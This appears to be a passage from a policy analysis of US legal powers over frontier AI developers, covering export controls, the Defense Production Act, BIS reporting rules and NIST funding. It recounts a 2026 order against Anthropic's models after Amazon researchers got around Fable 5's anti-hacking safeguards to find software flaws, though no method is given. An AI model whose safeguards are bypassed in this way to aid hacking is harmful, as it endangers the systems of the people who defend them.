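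### Whether the Act is still in force

An approval system based on Title I would also have depended on Congress renewing the Act before it expired. The autumn 2025 lapse covered Title I, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. During those weeks, a developer could have argued that nobody had the power to refuse it permission to train. Congress then renewed the Act only until 30 January 2026, and later until 30 September.

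The stopgap funding law of September 2026 extended the Act again, to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026, 1 September). The House passed it on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not agreed on another by the end of November. Senators expected one that would last until February or March, but it would extend the Act only if Congress included a clause to do so.

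The House bill to renew the Act until 2031 would also narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president could use Title I's priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This might not stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency himself, but he would have to name the emergency publicly before giving a developer an order.

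If the Act lapses on 11 December, the president will lose the power to issue new Title I orders but will not immediately lose the power to demand information. The power to sponsor voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

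## Whether export controls and other statutes could have gone further

A president who could not use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require pre-approval or order a halt would have had to look to other statutes. The fullest survey of them is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank. It concludes that a full system for licensing AI hardware, the training of frontier models and their release would almost certainly need new legislation. It also ranks the existing powers that could supply parts of such a system, starting with the DPA, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal money and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

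### What each power could require

BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license before they go to some or all foreign countries. The regulations define "export" broadly. It can include posting non-public data on the internet or showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A control on model weights could therefore affect where a developer stores them and which of its employees may handle them.

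BIS can also act fast by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular export without BIS first proposing a public rule. It sent Nvidia one on 26 August 2022, immediately requiring a license to sell certain chips to China and Russia.

Export controls apply to transfers abroad and to foreign nationals in the United States. They do not cover an American company that trains a model at home with American staff and sells it only to Americans. The regulations also generally exclude "published" software, meaning software that anyone may obtain and share. A developer that releases its weights publicly is therefore harder to control than one that sends them to a single foreign data center.

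The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for Biden's proposed cloud rules, is similarly limited to transactions involving a foreign country or national. The president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" these transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. LawAI suggests that he could require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from the act, and no court has decided whether model weights are informational materials.

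In February 2026 the Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used the act to put tariffs on imports from most of the world, and six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They rejected the government's argument that a president who may ban imports may also take the milder step of taxing them. A safety condition on foreign sales would be easier to defend than a tariff, because it prohibits the sales that fail it, and the act mentions prohibition. But three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, so a president could not count on the courts to relax that doctrine whenever a case touches on foreign affairs.

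Conditions on federal contracts reach further into a company. The president sets policy for government purchasing, and agencies already add special clauses to some contracts, such as a clause on ozone-depleting chemicals when they buy refrigerators. LawAI describes a clause that would forbid contractors from publishing an advanced model until someone had reviewed it and found it safe. A stricter version would also forbid them from doing business with companies that ignored the rule.

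LawAI expected courts to uphold safety conditions on contracts, because courts require only a "reasonably close nexus" between such conditions and economical and efficient purchasing. That may be optimistic, since in 2022 and 2023 three federal appeals courts kept Biden from enforcing a vaccination requirement for contractors' employees based on the same statute. The president's position is weaker still for grants, because the power to attach conditions to them belongs mainly to Congress. A company can also turn down the money, as Anthropic was ready to do in its dispute with the Pentagon.

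The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commission has used this test against companies with poor data security, most of which settled and agreed to improve their security and undergo outside audits. Several settlements required the company to delete models it had trained on illegally collected data. These settlements are a better precedent for ordering deletion than anything in the DPA.

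The FTC could try the same approach with a developer that releases a model without reasonable safety testing, but it would have to proceed one company at a time and show a likely injury to consumers. Helping someone make a biological weapon does not fit easily into that category of harm, and LawAI saw little sign that the FTC wanted that role. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act would have been easier to use. It lets the commission demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so it offered a second possible legal basis for reports like those Biden wanted.

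| Power | Training in the US | Storing weights | Release to Americans | Access from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only where foreign staff take part | Yes, if the weights go abroad or foreign staff can reach them | Only as a side effect | Yes for weights, disputed for hosted models |
| IEEPA | Only where a foreign person takes part | Only where a foreign person takes part | No, for American developers | Yes, unless the model is "informational materials" |
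| Federal contract conditions | Contractors only | Contractors only | Contractors only | Contractors only |
| FTC consumer protection | Indirectly, through settlements | Where poor security harms consumers | Case by case | Little |

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which is further down LawAI's ranking, comes closest to letting a president shut down a training run. It allows a president who proclaims a war or national emergency to close or seize certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as aids to navigation. That definition arguably covers most of the computers in a data center. No president has used the power in this way, and LawAI doubted that courts would let one apply it to AI.

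### Publishing code as speech

BIS could try to close the gap for published software by requiring a license before anyone posts a dangerous model's weights. The government required such a license for encryption software in the 1990s, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing requirement was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts very rarely allow. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Opponents of a license for publishing weights could therefore cite a famous case, but it produced no binding appellate decision.

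Their argument would also be weaker than Bernstein's in one respect, because programmers read source code and learn from it, whereas weights are billions of numbers that only a computer can use. LawAI thought this made weights easier to restrict, but noted that scholars still dispute when code counts as expression. The objection is weakest against controls on private software, which BIS has long restricted in much the same way as physical goods. So the First Amendment protects a developer that publishes its weights more than one that keeps them secret and sells access.

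Regulating conduct might get around the problem. BIS already requires Americans to get a license before they "support" work on weapons of mass destruction or the military intelligence services of certain countries. Giving such a user access to a model might count as support, even if the software is public. But the rule depends on what the developer knows about the user, and a developer who posts weights on a website usually knows nothing about the people who download them.

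### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration did eventually require permission to export some model weights. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, mostly concerned chips, but it also required authorization to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control on weights covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. The order had required developers to report how they protected such weights, but under the rule they would have needed permission to send them to many countries.

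A developer could still have trained the model, sold access to it over the internet, or escaped the control by publishing the weights, though few companies would give away their best model just to avoid applying for a license. The rule also came very late. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, its compliance date was 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce also stopped enforcing it.

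BIS took another eighteen months to formally remove the entry for model weights from its control list, in a rule effective on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the Trump administration decided in June 2026 to control a model in a different way.

### The order against Anthropic

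On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg story. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

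Violating export controls carried much heavier penalties than violating Biden's reporting requirement. For a willful violation, the Export Control Reform Act allows a fine of up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine under section 705 of the DPA, and up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

Lutnick acted after Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had brought on the controls (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on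 latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that in the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every other model the company tested could do so too.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation under which BIS may send an "is informed" letter when an export could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual support. But a regulation about particular countries is a strange basis for a ban on every foreign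 national, including a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

The larger difficulty is whether using a hosted model is an export. The customer receives answers, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the machine-readable version, even though a patient engineer can work back from object code to the source. By the same logic, the government could hardly call every chat with Fable 5 a release of the model just because a rival might train a copy on its answers.

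Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition. This theory could support a control on dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block those answers, a point the two sides disputed.

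Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether he had followed the steps that the act requires for emerging technologies, including public notice and consultation with other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told another House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer fits the military-intelligence ground better than the emerging-technology ground that the members had asked about.

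### How the dispute ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about misuse.

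The law firm Spencer Fane published the terms in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say what would count as a breach and offered the company no hearing or appeal.

No court ruled on any of this. Anthropic complied and negotiated. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, which had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion.

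A company would have found it hard to challenge the ban in court. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must therefore show that officials went beyond what the export statute or the Constitution permits, not just that they reasoned badly. A court could still have considered the argument over the meaning of "export", but probably not a complaint that the Amazon report contained too little evidence to justify a ban.

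### The request to OpenAI

Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

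OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company did this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company proposed names and the government gave feedback on them. Commerce Department staff tested the model further, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

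Officials and critics described the arrangement differently. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said the country had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The official's and Ball's descriptions can both be accurate, because OpenAI waited even though it had no legal duty to.

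It is hard to tell how much the fear of export controls contributed to that. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios's source, and might have agreed anyway. But it had just seen its main competitor lose its best product in an evening. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

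### Whether Biden could have done the same

The Anthropic order weakens the claim that the government could not have stopped a release under existing law. The Export Control Reform Act dates from 2018, and BIS sent its letter to Nvidia more than a year before Biden signed his order. No change in the statutes between then and June 2026 would explain why Lutnick could send such a letter about a model but his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, could not.

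If the Commerce Department had received the alarming report in the biological-weapons example, the DPA would have given officials no way to act on it. But BIS can also send "is informed" letters about exports that might contribute to biological weapons, and that ground would suit the case better than the military-intelligence regulation suited Fable 5. Biden could have told the Secretary to consider such a letter whenever a report showed a grave risk, but he did not.

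Such a letter would have been risky, though, because a judge might have found that access to a hosted model is not an export, and the government would then have lost this power over future models too. The administration's success against Anthropic is good evidence that a developer will comply with an order before challenging it, but it does not show much about how a court would have ruled, since the administration withdrew the order before anyone had to defend it. A developer that expected a ban to last two years rather than two weeks would have had much more reason to sue.

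The power also did not cover training itself. Anthropic could have kept training its next model throughout those 18 days and used Mythos 5 for its own research, as long as only Americans and permanent residents had access to it. Frontier developers depend heavily on foreign researchers, so losing them would have slowed training, but it would not have prohibited it. Rozenshtein warned that the order might shut out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

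Even the effect on American users was partly an accident. Lutnick banned access by foreign nationals, and Americans lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it can identify foreign nationals by the time of the next order, it will be able to cut them off and keep serving Americans in the United States, where export controls do not let the government restrict its sales.

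## The Commerce Department's record: a survey and two proposed rules

Under Biden, the Commerce Department carried out section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 with a mandatory survey of developers and two proposed rules, one on cloud customers and one on regular reports by developers. Only the survey was ever binding. By contrast, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. The table shows the number of days from the signing of the order.

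| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 0 | Biden signs the order |
| 26 January 2024 | 88 | BIS sends developers a mandatory survey |
| 28 January 2024 | 90 | Deadline for requiring reports from developers and for proposing cloud reports |
| 29 January 2024 | 91 | BIS publishes the proposed cloud rule |
| 29 April 2024 | 182 | Comments on the cloud rule close |
| 11 September 2024 | 317 | BIS publishes the proposed rule on regular reports |
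| 11 October 2024 | 347 | Comments on regular reports close |
| 20 January 2025 | 448 | Trump revokes the order |

### The survey of January 2024

BIS could meet the 90-day deadline because section 705 of the DPA lets officials demand information without first making a rule. Secretary Raimondo described the survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford on the day it went out. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that she said companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a large amount of computing power and about their safety testing. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days and that developers "now must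 share" their most important safety information.

That was true of the deadline but generous about the content. Biden had called for reports "on an ongoing basis", and the survey seems to have been a single request. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "pilot survey" in a September press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS explained in the Federal Register that month that its proposed rule would require companies that had answered the survey to report any changes "since the survey", so they had apparently not been sending updates. A developer could therefore have answered every question in early 2024 and begun planning a much larger model that summer without telling BIS.

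The survey may also have missed some owners of computing clusters, who had to report too. BIS said the survey went to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" dual-use foundation models, which would not include a data-center operator that only rented out its machines.

Grok-3, the general-purpose model most likely to have passed the threshold before the revocation, probably started training by mid-October 2024, nearly nine months after the survey. BIS could have learned about Grok-3 from the survey only if it had surveyed xAI and xAI had already planned the model.

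### The proposed rule on regular reports

The rule that BIS proposed in September would have replaced the single survey with a quarterly routine:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS if it plans, within the next six months, to conduct a training run above 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster above the cluster threshold.
2. BIS replies with questions about the company's training plans, its security, who holds its model weights and the results of its red-team tests.
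3. The company has 30 days to answer. It gets 14 days to complete an answer that BIS finds incomplete, and seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company that has given notice once must write again in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it has nothing to report.

A company that planned a training run well ahead would normally report it in two notices before starting, because each notice covers the next six months and a new one is due every three months. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all the new respondents combined is about the work of two and a half full-time employees.

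The proposal fixed several weaknesses in the order's interim terms. It clearly covered training runs that were in progress or planned, and it applied to any American company, university or individual above the thresholds, even one the survey had missed. BIS also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data center, but it raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters.

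The proposal would also have let BIS request any "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of a model, including tests for the chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers missing from the order's interim list. Section 4.2(a) contains no such category, although BIS presented it as something the section already required. A developer might have objected, but BIS could have replied that section 705 gave it wide discretion over what to ask.

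Like the order, the proposal did not require developers to run any tests or to wait for an answer from BIS before releasing a model.

### One model on the rule's calendar

When the survey went out, White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Carrier Management, 2024). Whether quarterly reporting would have achieved this depends on when a developer finishes its tests.

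Suppose the rule had taken effect on 1 January 2025 and Trump had left it in place. A developer has just decided to train a model on 25,000 H100 chips, starting on 1 March. Training, including fine-tuning, takes 117 days and slightly exceeds 10^26 operations. The developer tests the model in July and releases it on 1 August. BIS sends its questions two weeks after each notice, and the developer uses its full 30 days to answer.

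| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The developer gives notice of the planned run |
| 28 February | It answers BIS's questions on its plans and security |
| 1 March | Training begins |
| 15 April | The developer gives notice again, with training under way |
| 29 May | It answers a second set of questions, perhaps with early test results |
| 26 June | Training ends |
| 15 July | Third notice is due |
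| 25 July | The developer finishes its red-team tests |
| 1 August | It releases the model |
| 28 August | Answers to the third set of questions are due |

BIS would have learned of the training run 45 days before it began, which is the rule's main strength. But it would not have received the final test results until 27 days after the model's release. Even if BIS had sent its questions on the day of the July notice, the answers would not have been due until 14 August, still after the release. A more cautious developer that waited until 15 September to release the model would have reported the results 18 days before release. But if the developer had run another test on 29 August, the day after submitting its answers, BIS might not have seen the result until 28 November.

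The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so the whole schedule could have slipped if officials were busy. BIS could have required final test results a certain number of days before release, but the proposal did not mention release.

The rule is also ambiguous about what the July notice must cover. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that companies would report activities from the past quarter as well as those planned for the next six months, but the rule's instruction for quarterly notices covers only planned activities. The developer in the example has finished training by 15 July. If it has no other large run planned, it could read the rule as letting it confirm that it has nothing to report, and BIS might then never ask for the final test results.

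This gap would have mattered less for a developer that always had another large model in preparation. Its next notice would have led BIS to send new questions, which had to cover the test results of "any developed dual-use foundation model", including the one it had just released. BIS could also have told the developer in its first set of questions to send later results as they came in. One more sentence in the final rule would have closed the gap, and public comments are meant to prompt such corrections.

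### Cloud customer screening

The cloud rule began with Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. To deal with foreign hackers who rented servers from American companies and moved on before investigators could trace them, he directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department asked for public comments that September, but "no rule was forthcoming" (Mayer Brown, 2024). Biden revived the project in his AI order and added a requirement to report foreign customers' large training runs.

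The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its combined proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on a Monday, the day after the deadline. It would require cloud companies to collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would then verify the identities of foreign customers, including anyone who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Companies could design their own procedures, but they would have to certify them to the department each year and make their foreign resellers adopt similar ones.

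A cloud company would also have 15 days to report a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The report would identify the customer and state how much computation the run would use, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected its model weights. If a foreign laboratory signed a contract on 1 February to rent chips from 1 March, BIS would hear of the run by 16 February, without waiting for a quarterly date, but it would not receive safety test results.

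BIS left the definition of a reportable model to later notices. Until it defined the term, a foreign customer's training run was reportable only if it met both the model threshold and the cluster threshold, according to the order's text in the Federal Register. A four-month run on 25,000 H100s would not have been reportable, because the cluster is too small by most ways of counting.

Unlike the developers' reporting duty, the cloud proposal included a power to block access. After an investigation, the Secretary could prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for a foreign person, or for people in a foreign country, linked to malicious hacking. These measures could last a year and were renewable. It is unclear how quickly they would have applied, because BIS's explanation gave 30 days, one paragraph of the draft rule imposed them immediately, and another gave cloud companies at least 180 days. The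 power came from Trump's 2021 order and depended on evidence of hacking, so BIS could not have used it merely because a foreign model looked dangerous.

The department received 21 comments on its 2021 notice. Many supported record-keeping, but some predicted that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. Most expected the rules to burden cloud companies, and some warned that foreign customers would move to foreign competitors. Others worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. BIS responded by leaving out national identification numbers, offering exemptions to companies with good security programs, and excluding the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. A subsidiary running its own data centers abroad could therefore have fallen outside the rule. The comments predated the AI reporting requirement, so they don't show what cloud companies thought of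 it.

For cloud companies, though not for developers, Biden told the Commerce Secretary only to "propose regulations". A separate subsection authorized her to issue final rules but set no deadline. The department therefore fulfilled the instruction by publishing its proposal, which also covered the checks on foreign resellers' customers about three months before that part was due.

The cloud companies' customers would not have noticed any change for some time. BIS planned to give the companies up to a year to comply with parts of a final rule. Even if it had issued the rule in September 2024, some requirements might not have applied until September 2025.

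### After the revocation

Neither proposal became a final rule. In November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the developers' rule as unfinished. The order it was meant to carry out was revoked two months later. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the cloud rule as not enacted. BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn either proposal, but a proposed rule has no legal force.

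Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order weakened the legal support for the two proposals to different degrees. A March 2025 White House notice recorded that revocation but listed the 2021 cloud order without noting any revocation. The identity checks therefore still had a presidential order behind them, while the reports on foreign training runs did not. BIS could still have surveyed developers under section 705 after January 2025, but it was no longer directed to do so.

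The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of the cloud problem in November 2026, when its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls meant to stop foreign companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This is stricter than the 2024 proposal, which mainly required reports, but it covers fewer customers. For example, the 2024 proposal would have covered a French laboratory renting American chips, but the new license requirement does not target such a customer.

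### Why the rules took so long

BIS did not explain in its September 2024 notice why 229 days passed between the survey and the proposal. Several explanations are plausible, and the public record supports some better than others.

The need to consult the public is the best documented explanation, but it accounts for little of the delay before September. Section 709 of the DPA requires at least 30 days for comments on a new regulation, and BIS allowed exactly 30. BIS then had 101 days before the revocation to read the comments and write a final rule, which is not long for a federal agency. It also classed the proposal as a "significant regulatory action", which normally means a White House review of up to 90 days before publication. That review could account for part of the delay before September.

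The bureau was busy with export controls. On 6 September 2024, five days before the reporting proposal appeared, it imposed worldwide license requirements on quantum computing items and some chipmaking equipment, according to Winston & Strawn's law firm note *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, called Biden's last chip rule, issued in January 2025, the culmination of a four-year effort to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Thea Rozman Kendler, who signed the reporting proposal, was the assistant secretary for export administration, so the two kinds of work shared at least one senior official. This doesn't prove that one delayed the other, and the bureau's capacity to do both also depended on its staff.

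BIS could finish export controls faster because Congress had largely exempted them from the usual procedures. It issued the September controls and the January 2025 rule on chips and model weights as interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency considers comments. The 2026 rule on remote access took effect the day it was published. The DPA also allows temporary regulations without prior comment, but only in urgent and compelling circumstances. BIS would have struggled to show urgency when it thought virtually no existing model exceeded the threshold.

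BIS may have been legally cautious, but this is undocumented. It devoted much of its notice to tying the reports to national defense, as an agency worried about a lawsuit might. But it had already used the same statute to send a binding survey within 88 days of the order, so any legal doubts it had cannot have been very serious.

Companies are on record objecting to the cost of cloud screening years before the 2024 proposal. Industry opposition explains the delay in the developers' rule less well, because formal objections such as Omaar's arrived only after BIS had published the proposal. Companies may have complained privately before then, but there is no public evidence that this slowed BIS down.

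### Whether the charge of delay is fair

BIS put a legally binding demand on developers almost at once, so critics are wrong to say that the government did nothing for 317 days. Few federal agencies could have completed a new regulation in 90 days. The fairer complaint is that BIS let the information go out of date. It could have sent the same companies a second survey in the summer of 2024 without a new rule, but in its September notice it mentioned only the January survey. A regulation was still worth writing because it would have reached companies that BIS had not identified, but BIS could have repeated the survey while it worked on the rule.

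The Commerce Department might not have finished the regulation even if it had started earlier. The cloud rule was ready for comment on day 91 and was still only a proposal on day 448. A final rule might not have lasted either, since the Trump administration could have stopped enforcing it, as it did with Biden's rule on chips and model weights.

But even a few months in force could have mattered. If quarterly reporting had begun by 15 July 2024, xAI's notice on that date would have had to include any plan to start training Grok-3 in October. BIS could have had answers about the company's security by the end of August, before training began.

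## Budgets and staff available to read the reports

Officials would have had to judge any answers that BIS received about xAI's security. A report can't constrain a developer if no official can tell whether the findings are alarming. To judge a biological-weapons trial, for example, an official needs to know whether the developer recruited enough volunteers, whether the specialists scored the plans fairly, and whether the model's safeguards were on during the test.

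In section 2(g) of the order, Biden promised to increase the government's capacity to regulate AI and to attract specialists into public service, but he could not appropriate the money for this himself.

### One office could compel, another could test

Two parts of the Commerce Department were responsible for the work. BIS could demand information under section 705. The AI Safety Institute, which the department set up at NIST after the order, had technical staff but no power to compel anything, so it had to ask developers for any model it wanted to test. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) describes the whole agency as "non-regulatory".

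Both bodies were under Secretary Raimondo, so she could have told BIS to share the developers' answers with the institute. There is no public evidence on whether she did. The institute was hardly ready to help when the survey went out in January 2024. Congress first funded it about six weeks later, in a spending law that included up to $10 million to establish it, as FedScoop reported.

BIS was a larger organization, with a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024, the same as the year before. Its Office of Technology Evaluation normally runs industry surveys and probably ran this one too. But since 2022 the bureau had taken on broad new controls on trade with Russia and on chip sales to China, and most of its staff were export licensing officers, analysts and enforcement agents. People hired for that work could check whether a company had answered every question, but few could have judged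 the quality of a red-team test.

Reading the reports would have cost little. If officials had spent as long reading them as BIS expected companies to spend writing them, the work would have occupied two and a half people. At $163,796 each, the highest salary in NIST's 2024 hiring plan, they would have cost about $410,000 a year before benefits. The complaint that the government had too few staff to read the reports is therefore weak, but the complaint that it had too few to check them is much stronger, because checking also requires testers, computers and access to the models.

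### What Congress gave the institute

The institute's first funding came out of a shrinking NIST budget. The total fell from $1,627.3 million in fiscal 2023 to $1,460.0 million in fiscal 2024, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024). More than half of the drop was in money that NIST only passes on to local projects chosen by members of Congress. NIST's own programs lost about $75 million, or 6 percent. Research lost $33 million of that, and the institute's $10 million had to come out of what remained.

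The other $42 million in cuts came from NIST's facilities budget. NIST already had a maintenance backlog of more than $1 billion, and Szakal describes "decaying buildings and systems". Of the $87.8 million left for facilities, $54.6 million went to recurring annual costs. If NIST spent the remaining $33 million on the backlog every year, clearing it would take about 30 years, even if nothing else broke. AI testers don't need most of NIST's laboratories, so the buildings mattered to the institute mainly because they competed with it for money.

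In March 2024 Biden asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for NIST's work on AI, including the institute, in fiscal 2025. This would have raised the program from $35 million and 28 positions to $82.7 million and 72. NIST planned to hire 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, four program managers and four support staff. The list included no biologists or chemists, so the institute would have had to borrow them from elsewhere in NIST or from other agencies. NIST expected to evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025 and 12 in 2029 if it got the money, and none if it didn't.

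The request had support well beyond the safety groups. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that more than 80 organizations, including companies, trade associations and universities, had signed a letter asking Congress to fund it in full. In the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, who had criticized the order for not requiring tests, welcomed the money, though his group wanted more.

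Despite the shortage, NIST was on track in May to meet all its deadlines under the order, according to its director, Laurie Locascio. But she said it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute (Axios, *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies*, 2024).

Congress did not provide the increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows laboratory funding of $857.2 million for fiscal 2025, the same as in 2024. An increase that year could not have helped much anyway, because fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024, only 111 days before Trump revoked the order, and NIST would have spent much of that time recruiting and training new employees. To have the staff in place for the first reports, Biden would have needed money from Congress before he signed the order.

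### Ten million dollars in proportion

The institute's successor still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British budget is therefore roughly $80 million. The table lists both budgets beside the cost of the 117-day training run from the earlier examples.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
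| Salaries of two and a half people to read the reports for a year | $0.4 million |
| The American institute, per year | up to $10 million |
| Biden's requested increase for all of NIST's AI work | $47.7 million |
| The British institute, per year | about $80 million |
| One training run just above 10^26 operations | $140 million |

The institute's annual budget would pay for about eight days of that training run. This shows how much richer the developers are, but it exaggerates the institute's difficulty, since testers don't have to train the models they test. A fairer comparison is with the British government, which spent eight times as much as the institute on the same kind of work, although the most capable models come from American companies.

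### Staff and money after the revocation

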